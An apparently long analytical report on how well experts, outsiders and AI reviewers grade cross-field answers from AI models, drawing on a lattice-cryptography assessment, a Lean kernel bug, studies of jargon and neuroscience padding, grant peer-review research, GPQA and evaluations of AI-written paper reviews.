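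The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, addressed the separate question of whether the standards were still safe. These lattices consist of several components, each of size n. For a fixed number of components, the attack takes roughly n^(c log n) steps, where c is a constant. The number of steps grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected, but the attack's growth rate doesn't determine how many steps it takes at any particular size.

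In the standards, n is 256, so log n is 8 in base 2 and the attack needs 256^(8c), or 2^(64c), steps. If c were 1, that would be 2^64 steps, which large ordinary computers can manage. If c were 16, it would be 2^1024, which is out of reach for any conceivable machine. The growth rate is the same for both of these illustrative values, so someone had to work out the actual number of steps. CIRG did so with help from AI models, and concluded that the attack needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need much less computation and are already impractical.

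The panel also pointed out that the speedup applies as n grows, whereas designers who want more security from ML-KEM or ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add components. So anyone who concluded from the theorem that the standards were broken would have overlooked a transfer condition. Lean couldn't have caught this mistake, because the step from the theorem to the standards isn't part of the proof. Catching it took people who knew both the mathematics and the design of the standards.

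Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, lists other details that strongly affect whether an attack succeeds, such as the size of the random errors that hide the secret. Ryan also notes that Anthropic states in its own paper that the attacks aren't practical against the two standards. A reader who got that far would have had the right answer without any calculation. Some news coverage still described the work as cracking advanced encryption, according to Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a blog post by Richard DeMillo. DeMillo also links to a file in which Anthropic lists where its Lean code departs from the papers.

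On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards. It urged organisations to move to them faster. CIRG gave similar advice, but it also expects the attack to improve soon, and recommended choosing the highest security level each application can support. No proof checker can grade a forecast of how much the attack will improve, because that depends on research nobody has done yet.

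Cryptographers often have to make this kind of judgement. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The reduced version scrambles the data fewer times than full AES does. The attack works, but only an expert can judge how much it reveals about the full cipher. Anthropic reported no current effect on systems in use.

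### Cost, single events and false passes

Tests are expensive even in a field where they are easy to run. Si and colleagues picked prompting partly because such ideas need so little equipment, but they still paid their researchers $20 an hour and a bonus of $600, or about $2,660 for an average project before computing costs. In the first study, each idea received about two reviews at $25 each, so trying an idea cost roughly fifty times as much as having experts read it. Sehwag and colleagues used published experiments instead of running their own, but writing and checking the questions still took 7,380 hours of experts' time and cost $336,000. A real trial of a drug or a change in banking law could take years.

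The lattice attack can't be tried because it would need a large quantum computer and an impractical amount of time. The panel had to estimate instead of using the obvious test of an attack on a cipher, which is to recover a secret key.

Some claims are about events that happened only once. Nobody can rerun the crisis of 2007–2009 with banks that had no assets in common to see whether they would have survived. Economists can check whether banks with similar assets failed together, but someone then has to judge how far that supports the explanation that shared assets caused the failures.

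Forecasts of rare events are also hard to grade. Suppose one model puts the chance of a banking crisis at 10% a year and another at 20%, and the second is right. A crisis next year would be only weak evidence for the second model, since it is just twice as likely under that model as under the first. If each year is independent of the others, records would typically have to cover nearly 70 years to favour the correct model by 20 to 1. Grading works better for forecasts that someone can check every day.

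A wrong answer can also pass a test. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it only because of a bug in the kernel, as Lean's creator explains (de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). An independent checker also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug, which the checker's developers had fixed a week earlier. Lean's developers wrote a fix for the kernel bug within an hour of it being reported to them.

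*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that users can now recheck a proof with four additional kernels, one of which has been formally proved consistent. This makes another false proof much less likely to get through, but it doesn't help if someone has stated the theorem wrongly.

Outside mathematics, false passes are harder to rule out. One of the six projects that lost their human raters aimed to make a model's answers fit different cultures better, and an AI judge scored it instead. A reviewer objected that the judge might be responding to a quirk of the data. This kind of test still relies on an opinion, so it has all the weaknesses of AI judges.

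### A test for the answer about banks

Testing the answer about banks requires a simulation in which banks lend to one another, hold some of the same assets and sell them under pressure. The tester first sets the loans so that each failure would bring down three other banks through lending alone, as the answer assumes. The tester then strengthens a random 70% of the banks, makes one bank fail and counts the failures over many runs.

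Testing exactly 67% would not be informative, because it is so close to the threshold that even a harmless chain of failures would die out very slowly. At 70%, each failure should lead to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 more if the formula holds, so a crisis should end after an average of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 failures. If failures instead spread through much of a large system, strengthening 67% of banks won't stop a crisis. The tester can then switch off the asset sales and rerun the simulation. If the chains shrink to about ten failures, falling prices caused the wider spread.

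A banking expert could build this simulation without knowing any epidemiology, because anyone who studies bank failures already has reasons to include asset sales. This is an advantage over a panel, whose members would have to notice that the epidemic formula omits asset sales.

The advantage disappears if the person who builds the simulation starts from the model's answer. A simulation that included loans but left out shared assets would repeat the answer's mistake, and the answer would pass. Someone who knows banking therefore has to decide what goes into the simulation and judge whether it behaves like real banks, with only a handful of past crises for comparison.

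## Whether expertise in the right field changes the verdict

All four views include a role for people who know a field, even if only to set up a test, but they disagree about how much that knowledge improves a verdict. If experts judge no better than educated outsiders, developers can stop looking for expert graders. If experts judge much better but only within their own field, an expert in one field has no such advantage on the part of a combined answer that draws on the other.

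Expertise can also change a verdict without improving it, because experts may just grade more strictly. For example, suppose three people grade a set of answers, half of which are right.

| Grader | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | All answers approved | Approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 80% | 60% | 70% | 57% |
| Stricter grader | 64% | 48% | 56% | 57% |
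| More accurate grader | 80% | 32% | 56% | 71% |

The stricter grader rejects a random fifth of the answers the outsider would approve, so the remaining approved answers are as unreliable as before. The more accurate grader approves the same share of answers as the stricter one, so average scores can't distinguish the two. Researchers can tell them apart only if they know which answers were right.

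Psychologists have tested whether expertise affects people's judgments by writing good and bad explanations themselves and asking people with different training to rate them. Studies of grant review use real experts and real proposals, but researchers can seldom tell which proposals were good.

### Explanations padded with another science

People who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) used findings like this to test how people judge explanations. A good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some versions added that researchers had used brain scans to trace the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. This detail is irrelevant because knowing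 where in the brain the mistake happens doesn't explain why it happens.

Novices, students on a neuroscience course and neuroscience experts all preferred the good explanations. But adding irrelevant neuroscience made explanations, especially bad ones, more satisfying to the novices and students, though not to the experts. Later experiments mostly support the finding that such padding makes poor explanations more satisfying and does little for sound ones. If raters based their verdicts on these impressions, padding would lead them to approve more bad answers and about the same number of good ones.

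Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) extended the test to six sciences, for example by adding chemistry to explanations in biology. *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, a conference abstract, reports that the effect appears in several sciences whenever an explanation mentions smaller parts or more fundamental processes.

*Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) tested 580 people with graduate-level training in one of the six sciences or in philosophy. Scientists who judged explanations from other sciences still rated them more highly when they were padded with irrelevant information, and expertise seems to have protected them only in their own field. In his argument about epistemic trespassing, Ballantyne similarly assumes that skill in one field often fails to carry over to another.

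In several experiments, people with an introductory knowledge of neuroscience were as susceptible as people with none. Resistance seems to require at least an undergraduate degree in a relevant subject.

When an answer pads a claim in one field with material from another, expertise in either field can keep a reader from being swayed. In a 2015 experiment by Diekmann and others, hiring specialists judged a personality test whose description included neuroscience, and the neuroscience didn't sway them. Their expertise was in the field of the claim, so they could presumably judge the test without it. In Eriksson (2012), the people who resisted the padding knew the field it came from. Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge two research abstracts, one from anthropology and one from sociology, after adding a meaningless equation to one of them. Participants tended to rate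 the abstract with the equation higher, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not.

So knowing either field can be enough to see that borrowed material contributes nothing. Panels of single-field experts may therefore be able to catch at least this flaw.

### Why readers trust terms they can't follow

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people to find out why technical language impresses readers who don't understand it. One topic was candy that gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation was that crushing the candy can produce light. Another version added jargon about colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves, but still didn't explain how crushing produces light.

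Participants found circular explanations 0.68 points more satisfying when jargon was added to the text and 0.40 points more satisfying when it replaced plain words. For complete explanations, which covered every step from cause to effect, adding jargon made no clear difference to satisfaction, but replacing plain words with jargon lowered it. Jargon did not make explanations easier to understand in either case, and it usually made them harder.

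Cruz and Lombrozo think readers assume that the jargon fills a gap. Even laypeople noticed that something was missing from the circular explanations, but they noticed it less when the explanations contained jargon. Someone who reads that scented candles cause bladder cancer by changing "base excision repair mechanisms" will probably assume that these mechanisms explain how the candles cause cancer. The effect persisted when Cruz and Lombrozo invented words such as "dryholysis", so readers weren't learning anything from the terms. Jargon made the writer seem more expert whether the explanation was circular or complete, but it didn't make complete explanations more satisfying, so trust in the writer can't explain the whole effect.

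This account fits the answer about banks well. The answer contains no reason why an epidemic formula should apply to banks, and a rater who sees "an R0 of 3" where the reason should be may mistake it for one.

Two simple exercises reduced the effect. In one experiment, participants answered a follow-up question that only a complete explanation would have prepared them for. In another, participants wrote their own explanation. Writing one lowered their satisfaction by 0.42 points for circular explanations with jargon and raised it slightly for those without.

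A developer could copy this by asking raters to write down why the formula should work for banks before they give a verdict. Raters who can't explain it will at least realize that. But they might also be unable to explain a sound answer, such as one that uses compound interest to predict the growth of bacteria, and reject it too, which would make them stricter without making them more accurate. The follow-up question avoided this problem in the experiment because the complete explanations contained what participants needed to answer it. So the exercise should work best when sound answers state the conditions under which a formula transfers to another field.

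### How large the effect is

In a meta-analysis, researchers combined 60 experiments on how adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations affects non-experts' ratings of them. On average, the neuroscience raised ratings by 0.25 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of an explanation with the neuroscience would be higher than a random rating of one without it about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the neuroscience had no effect.

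The results vary widely around that average, and a comparable new experiment could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect (−0.22) to a large positive one (0.72). The average is probably also too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. Only one of the four unpublished studies the researchers knew of had found a significant effect. When they left out eight extreme results, the average fell to 0.20.

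The effect was larger when the same people rated material both with and without neuroscience. In a 2013 experiment by Schweitzer and others, a brain picture raised ratings by half a standard deviation among people who had already seen a version without it, but had no effect on ratings among people who saw the picture first. Psychologists found this somewhat reassuring, since people rarely see the same material in both forms. But raters who compare two model answers to the same question are in much the same position as Schweitzer's participants.

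Adding neuroscience influenced people's satisfaction and their sense of having understood more than it influenced jury verdicts or how convincing they found the material. A rater who picks the better of two answers may therefore be more easily swayed by it than one who judges whether an answer is correct. In another experiment in the meta-analysis, neuroscience made readers think they had understood a text better, although tests showed no improvement, so padding can make a grader more confident as well as more lenient.

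Two recent attempts to repeat the original findings, both reported in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), gave mixed results. In the first, a class of undergraduates gave their highest ratings to good explanations without neuroscience. In the second, a preregistered online study of 430 people with varying expertise, added neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among the less expert. People at every level of expertise rated good explanations above bad ones, but the differences were surprisingly small. A rater can therefore ignore irrelevant neuroscience and still fail to notice that an explanation is bad.

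In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments and found no effect. Like Hopkins and colleagues, they added irrelevant material from more fundamental sciences, in some cases using identical texts. They suggest that the effect is weaker than psychologists had thought and may be changing over time.

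This is hard to reconcile with Cruz and Lombrozo's results, which also came from large preregistered experiments. But Cruz and Lombrozo found a benefit only for circular explanations and often used jargon from the same science, so the two teams weren't testing quite the same thing. Padding most likely has a small average effect that depends heavily on the explanation and on how people rate it. That makes expertise somewhat less valuable, because an expert's ability to resist padding doesn't improve many verdicts if outsiders hardly fall for it.

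### Why a borrowed formula is harder to judge than padding

The answer about banks gets its 67% from the epidemic formula, whereas the sentence about the frontal lobe could be deleted without making the explanation any worse. The experiments therefore test an easier skill than the one a grader needs. Participants only had to see that the borrowed material contributed nothing, while a grader of the answer about banks has to see that the formula depends on a condition that banks don't meet.

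The hiring specialists could ignore the neuroscience because they knew how to judge a personality test. A banking expert can't ignore the formula in the same way, because they might know how banks fail and still believe that epidemiologists had found a shortcut.

Another difference is that Hopkins and colleagues studied explanations that borrow from a more fundamental science, such as biology explained with chemistry. Epidemiology isn't more fundamental than banking, so a preference for fundamental explanations wouldn't favour the answer about banks, but the tendency to let technical terms fill gaps still could.

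A closer test would have four groups rate sound and unsound transfers written in the same fluent style: experts in the source field, experts in the target field, people who know both fields and people who know neither. None of these experiments did this. The 2019 result is still their most useful one for cross-field grading, because it suggests that scientists may judge another field's explanations much as laypeople do.

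### Closer reviewers and lower scores

Grant proposals are much more like a model's technical answers. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) turned a real competition at an American medical school into an experiment. The school asked for research ideas on diseases of the hormone system and received 150 proposals. Boudreau and colleagues gave 142 accomplished researchers 15 random proposals each, making 2,130 pairs of evaluator and proposal. About a third of the evaluators had published on these diseases. All of the evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

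Boudreau and colleagues measured how close an evaluator's expertise was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's publications. The closest evaluators gave scores about 1.1 points lower than the most distant ones. Evaluators received their proposals at random, so the closest ones can't have been harsher simply because they got worse proposals.

Boudreau and colleagues considered three explanations for why evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. If distant evaluators just knew less, their scores should have been more scattered but not higher on average. If evaluators were promoting their own field, the closest ones should have given higher scores. The researchers therefore favoured the third explanation, that experts see more of what is in a proposal, and that most of what outsiders miss is faults. For example, an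 outsider can see that a cure for diabetes would be valuable, but it takes an expert to see that the proposed experiment won't work.

The explanation is plausible, and it would mean that experts are more accurate. But Boudreau and colleagues never learned which proposals were good. In the example of the three invented graders, this is like knowing only the share of all answers approved. Ranking the proposals by the closest evaluators' scores alone would have moved them by more than 30 places on average. This suggests that experts did more than subtract a point from every score, although some of the movement would come from relying on fewer evaluators.

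Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, found the same harshness in 1,450 ordinary reviews of 725 biomedical applications, where reviewers knew the applicants' names. Reviewers rated their own expertise on each application, and the most expert were harsher than the least expert by 0.84 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Harshness rose steadily with expertise, which counts against rivalry as the cause, because one would expect rivals to punish only the work closest to their own.

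Reviewers with more expertise didn't agree more about which applications deserve money, though perhaps they should have if experts are harsher because they see real faults. Gallo and colleagues counted an application as fundable if its average score was in the top 15%. Both reviewers scored these applications as fundable in 33% of cases when the pair had more expertise and 35% when it had less. On the remaining applications, 82% of the more expert pairs and 81% of the less expert ones agreed that the work was unfundable. However, nearly all the reviewers had considerable expertise, so the study compared experts with slightly less expert reviewers.

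In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They predicted that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject would agree more than general panel members. Instead, these experts disagreed about 10% more than general panel members and about 15% more than other reviewers who read applications in depth.

Greater disagreement among experts makes a single expert's score an unreliable basis for a grade. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that one of the funders would need 14 reviewers per application to reach the reliability that researchers usually call good. The disagreement doesn't prove that experts are less accurate, since two experts may each find a real fault that the other missed.

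### Whether the experts turned out to be right

Research on forecasting gives little reason to expect that experts will be right. In studies of politics and finance, people who know the topic have usually predicted events no better, or only slightly better, than people who don't. But many of these studies counted people as experts because of seniority or long experience, which don't guarantee knowledge of the particular question.

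In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) measured both that knowledge and how projects turned out. Their working paper covers 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder of mainly medical research. They used a language model to compare each proposal with the reviewer's publications, and counted the closest quarter of matches as expert. By this standard, a hormone specialist would be an expert on treating people at risk of diabetes, but not on treating bowel cancer that resists chemotherapy. For funded projects, they tracked publications, citations and public attention over at least five years.

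The experts' scores predicted these results, but the other reviewers' scores had no statistically significant relation to them. A proposal that an expert ranked one fifth of the scale lower went on to produce 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations. The contrast was smaller when Franzoni and colleagues treated expertise as a matter of degree. In that analysis, the same drop in rank went with 31% fewer citations when the reviewer had average expertise and 52% fewer when their expertise was one standard deviation above average.

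Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had somewhat more influence on funding decisions, but their scores predicted results no better than other reviewers' scores. A developer who recruits graders by reputation could easily make the same mistake.

But the experts also made larger errors on average than non-experts. An invented example shows how both can be true. Two reviewers score five projects, with 1 as the best score, and the projects later turn out to rank from 1 to 5.

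| Actual rank | Expert's score | Expert's error | Cautious outsider's score | Outsider's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The expert's errors add up to 7 and the outsider's to 6. But the outsider gave every project the same score, which is useless for choosing between them, while the expert correctly picked out the worst one. A cautious reviewer can keep errors small without knowing anything, so total error is a poor measure of knowledge.

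The real experts were similarly more accurate than non-experts when they gave poor scores, and less accurate when they gave the best ones. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that experts may overrate the importance of their own field, favour ideas that confirm what they already believe, or deliberately promote work in their area. The researchers found no sign that a preference for risky, novel projects was the cause.

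Even an unbiased expert might show this pattern, because one fatal fault is enough to reject a proposal or a cross-field answer. The same could apply to the reviewers in Si and colleagues' experiment, who were too optimistic about AI-generated ideas in their own field.

Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 experiments on peer review and similarly concludes that it is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. Franzoni and colleagues describe contrary evidence from Danielle Li's study of panels at the US National Institutes of Health. Panels whose permanent members knew an applicant's work were better at recognising strong proposals but no better at recognising weak ones.

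### Why the grant studies don't settle the question

The studies also conflict on whether experts are strict. Experts in the Danish data were slightly more generous than other reviewers.

| Study | Who matched reviewers with proposals | Closer reviewers were | Later results known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Chance | Harsher | No |
| Gallo and colleagues | Staff, by expertise | Harsher | No |
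| Franzoni and colleagues | Staff, partly by expertise | More generous | For funded projects |

Boudreau and colleagues have the best evidence on strictness, because in the other two studies the experts may have reviewed different proposals than the other reviewers did. The Danish reviewers also sat on committees for years and could see who had applied, which gave them more opportunity to favour their own field.

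The lack of random assignment also weakens the finding that experts predict better. Mainstream proposals may be easier to judge, and they may be more likely to go to an expert because committees represent the main areas of a field. Experts would then look more perceptive than they are. Franzoni and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each reviewer's scores with the same reviewer's other scores, but they say they couldn't remove it.

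Nobody knows how the rejected proposals would have turned out. Franzoni and colleagues used reviewers' workloads to correct for this statistically. They assumed that a heavy workload affects which proposals win funding but not how good the funded research turns out to be. This assumption could be wrong if workloads are heaviest in the most popular competitions, where the winners may be stronger.

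Citations also differ from correctness. An expert shares the tastes of the colleagues who will later cite the work, and may be better at predicting whether they will like it than whether its results are true. An answer that says 67% of banks is enough is right or wrong regardless of who likes it.

Franzoni has since designed a trial that deals with the assignment problem (*Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, 2025). Each reviewer has at least one proposal that closely matches their expertise and one that matches it weakly, and is randomly assigned one kind to review. Reviewers predict the project's publications, citations and other results, and the researchers compare these predictions with what happened. The plan called for at least 490 reviews. The trial was due to run until mid-March 2026, according to Franzoni and Stanaj's *Causal impact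 of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (2026).

The trial can show whether closely matched expertise makes reviewers' predictions more accurate. But even the weakly matched reviewers work in biomedicine, so the trial can't show how an epidemiologist would judge a claim about banks.

It also won't show whether a grader needs to know both fields. Franzoni and colleagues argue in their working paper that a reviewer needs two kinds of knowledge. A reviewer who doesn't know a proposal's method has to take its claims on trust. One who knows the method but not the field can judge whether it would work in principle, but not whether it beats what others in the field have already tried. This is close to the argument for dual-domain expertise, but their data don't test it, because they gave each reviewer a single score for similarity to the proposal, and a reviewer could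 get a high score by knowing the method, the field or both.

### New combinations of familiar subjects

Boudreau and colleagues also measured something very close to cross-field borrowing. For each proposal, they checked whether any article in PubMed, a database of about 21 million biomedical articles, had already combined each pair of the proposal's subject keywords. They considered a proposal more novel when more of its pairs were new.

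Evaluators liked a little novelty but gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. This penalty was about as large as the difference in scores between evaluators close to the subject and those far from it, and it didn't depend on how close the evaluator was. If evaluators were marking down sound but unfamiliar combinations, experts were no less prone to it than anyone else.

This may help explain a puzzle Gallo and colleagues noticed. In Australia, interdisciplinary proposals won less funding than others. If reviewers are kinder to work outside their expertise, these proposals should have scored well, since few reviewers know every field a proposal covers. A penalty for unfamiliar combinations could have outweighed the kindness.

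Outsiders may therefore overrate an unsound link between the fields because the terms impress them, while experts may underrate a sound one because nobody has made it before. The experts' error would lower the true approval rate, and a developer who worried only about fluent nonsense would miss it.

Highly novel proposals might also deserve their lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues could assign evaluators at random but not novelty, so they couldn't rule out that these proposals have worse prospects. Most untried combinations may well fail, but Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome would also have counted as highly novel.

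## How well people grade cross-field work by AI models

Grant reviewers mostly judge proposals written by people, but in several recent studies, people with different kinds of knowledge graded language model outputs, including some that combined two fields. Few of these studies had an independent record of which outputs were right, so they offer only rough evidence of how often graders make mistakes.

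### Experts outside their own field

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a benchmark of hard four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field wrote the questions. Two other experts in the same field then tried each question, as did three validators with equally advanced training in a different field. The validators could search the web freely but couldn't use language models, and they spent over half an hour per question on average.

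The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and the validators 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing. If the validators guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew only 12% of the answers. The questions were unusually hard for outsiders because Rein and colleagues paid writers extra for questions that experts could answer and validators couldn't.

The validators answered questions rather than grading answers, but we can estimate how they would do as graders. Suppose they approved a model's answer only if it matched the one they would have picked, and their wrong picks were spread evenly across the three wrong options. They would then approve 34% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones.

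Models have since overtaken both groups. GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, and by the end of 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset. The last two columns of the table assume a model that is right 90% of the time.

| Grader | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approved answers that are right | Rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator from another field | 34% | 22% | 93% | 88% |
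| Expert in the field | 65% | 12% | 98% | 78% |

Answers the validator approves are about as likely to be right as answers the validator rejects, so the verdict is almost useless here. Even for the expert, most rejected answers would be right. Real graders should do better because they can also read the model's reasoning, but fluent reasoning may mislead them.

Each GPQA question belongs to one field. When a single-field expert grades a cross-field answer, they are like GPQA's experts on the part in their own field, but like its non-expert validators on the rest.

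### Hypotheses that join two fields

In *CrossTrace*, Bouras (2026) had people rate hypotheses that combine fields. Bouras collected 1,389 chains of reasoning from recent papers, each leading from what researchers already knew to the paper's new hypothesis. Of these, 266 came from papers that applied computing methods to biological or clinical problems. Bouras trained a small language model on examples like these, then had it propose a hypothesis for each of several other papers from the starting point alone.

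Bouras, a medical student with research training in both biomedicine and AI, rated 30 of the results from 1 to 5. The six cross-domain hypotheses scored lowest overall, averaging 2.50. The two typical faults Bouras noticed were domain drift, in which the model replaced the paper's specific idea with a more generic one, and mechanism substitution, in which it replaced the paper's mechanism with "a plausible but unfaithful alternative".

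Mechanism substitution resembles the fault in the answer about banks, and a rater who doesn't know the right mechanism could easily miss it. But a mechanism that differs from the paper's isn't necessarily wrong, since both can be worth testing. Bouras doesn't report how often either fault occurred.

Three other reviewers then rated 15 hypotheses, five of each kind, without knowing how Bouras had built or trained the model. One specialised in clinical medicine, one in AI, and one in biomedicine and computational biology. They gave the cross-domain hypotheses an overall score of 3.67.

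| Hypotheses | Soundness: Bouras | Soundness: reviewers | Overall: Bouras | Overall: reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 3.55 | 4.40 | 3.45 | 4.33 |
| AI | 2.92 | 3.27 | 3.08 | 3.53 |
| Cross-domain | 3.00 | 3.60 | 2.50 | 3.67 |

The reviewers scored every kind of hypothesis higher than Bouras did, so their higher scores for the cross-domain ones don't show that Bouras, who knew both fields, saw faults that the specialists missed. On soundness, the gap for cross-domain hypotheses was 0.60 points, exactly the average across the three kinds. The overall scores differ more because the reviewers found the cross-domain hypotheses much more useful than Bouras did (4.27 against 2.83) and somewhat more novel, and neither has much to do with whether the mechanism works.

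The two sets of ratings used the same scales but are only loosely comparable. Bouras doesn't report whether the 15 hypotheses were among the 30, or whether the reviewers saw what the original papers had proposed. The samples are also so small that if Bouras had rated one of the six cross-domain hypotheses three points higher, the average for those six would have risen by half a point.

The reviewers agreed closely about soundness, with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.929. The version of this measure that Bouras used is

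ICC = V(outputs) / (V(outputs) + V(reviewers) + V(error)),

where each V is a part of the variance in the ratings. The first part comes from differences between the outputs, the second from some reviewers being stricter than others, and the third from everything else. An ICC of 0.929 therefore means that 93% of the variance came from the outputs themselves. For overall quality, the figure was only 0.447.

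The three reviewers agreed surprisingly closely on soundness for people from different fields, but they could have shared a blind spot. They may also have been influenced by how orderly the reasoning looked, since Bouras had trained the model to set it out in steps. The ICC covers all 15 hypotheses, so it would be high even if the reviewers mainly agreed that the biomedical ones were better. Only five hypotheses were cross-domain, which is too few to show how well the reviewers agreed on those.

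### What raters of combined ideas were judging

In *IDRBench*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash combine papers from different disciplines into research ideas. Six raters scored 60 of the ideas, and the abstracts averaged 3.96 out of 5 for correctness and 4.13 for clarity.

The raters, whom Shen and colleagues call experts, were master's and doctoral students in subjects such as robotics, machine learning and brain-computer interfaces. Some may have known both fields behind an idea, but Shen and colleagues didn't choose raters for that, and told them in the instructions that they didn't need to know the exact details of the two papers' abstracts.

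The raters didn't need to know more because "correctness" meant that an idea really combined the two papers and didn't stay within one discipline. An answer that applies an epidemic formula to banks could earn full marks by that standard.

Shen and colleagues also sent proposals to 56 researchers in nine disciplines. Each proposal combined two papers, at least one of them the recipient's own. In 80 evaluations of how well the proposals integrated the papers, the researchers gave 34 low scores (1 or 2), 31 high scores (4 or 5) and 15 in between. They rated clarity higher, with 40 high scores and 24 low ones. These researchers knew at least one of the papers thoroughly, which may explain why they gave lower scores than the students, but they also rated different proposals.

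In a separate test, models had to judge whether two papers could form a promising interdisciplinary idea. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected only about 42% of pairs drawn at random from different disciplines, but three people who looked at 70 such pairs found only 5.8% plausible. When a model accepts so many weak pairs, it is more important that someone can reject them.

In *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* (Kargupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2026), six doctoral researchers in AI and electrical engineering each supplied a problem from their own work, and a system suggested ideas from distant fields such as psychology. The researchers, as experts in the target field, gave the ideas 3.22 out of 5 for novelty and 3.00 for usefulness. Nobody checked whether the system had described the distant fields correctly or whether their ideas would apply to the researchers'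 problems.

In a larger test on 400 other problems, an AI judge preferred the system's top idea to the idea from a published interdisciplinary paper 71% of the time. Published ideas may be duller, but human reviewers also favoured AI ideas until someone tried them out.

### Specialists who check AI criticism

AI critics that might help a non-expert grade an answer also make mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens. They had three AI models review the manuscripts of 82 papers with public peer reviews from *Nature* and related journals, then divided the human and AI reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. Forty-five scientists, matched to the papers by subfield, spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they also judged whether it was important and, unless it was trivial, whether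 it was backed by enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

A non-expert who relied on one of these models would thus get a mistaken objection about one time in six. The models did better in the second column partly because their correct criticisms more often mattered. Human reviewers could list as many criticisms as they liked, but Kim and colleagues limited each model to five per paper, which may have helped the models by leaving less room for trivial ones.

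Only a specialist would recognise some of the mistakes. The scientists' most common complaint, in 54 of 260 comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses, was that the models lacked knowledge of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper because it gave outsiders too little detail to reproduce the analysis. A specialist replied that researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such details internal and don't normally have to publish them. A biologist grading this criticism might well have approved it, since it would be fair in many other sciences.

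Other mistakes took only careful reading to catch, so a patient non-expert could find them. In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that a model had described something as missing when it was in the paper. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution in China hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper gave an equation for that correction. How much expertise a grader needs therefore depends on the kind of error as well as the subject.

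A second scientist independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed with the first about correctness 85.8% of the time. But kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was only 0.28, because both scientists accepted most criticisms and so would often have agreed by chance. If both accepted the same share, these figures imply that each rejected about 11.1% of the criticisms. They disagreed on 14.2%, so each would have rejected 7.1% that the other accepted, leaving only 4.0% that both rejected. So when one scientist called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only about 36% of the time.

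Kim and colleagues prefer a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided ratings. Its value of 0.82 is a fair summary of how often the scientists agreed overall. But a grader's most important job is to catch errors, and even specialists in the same subfield often disagreed about which criticisms were errors.

The same problem may make AI graders look better than they are. On these criticisms, which two experts each rated, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts about correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the two experts agreed with each other. A grader that accepted every criticism as correct would agree with the experts about 89% of the time but would catch no errors.

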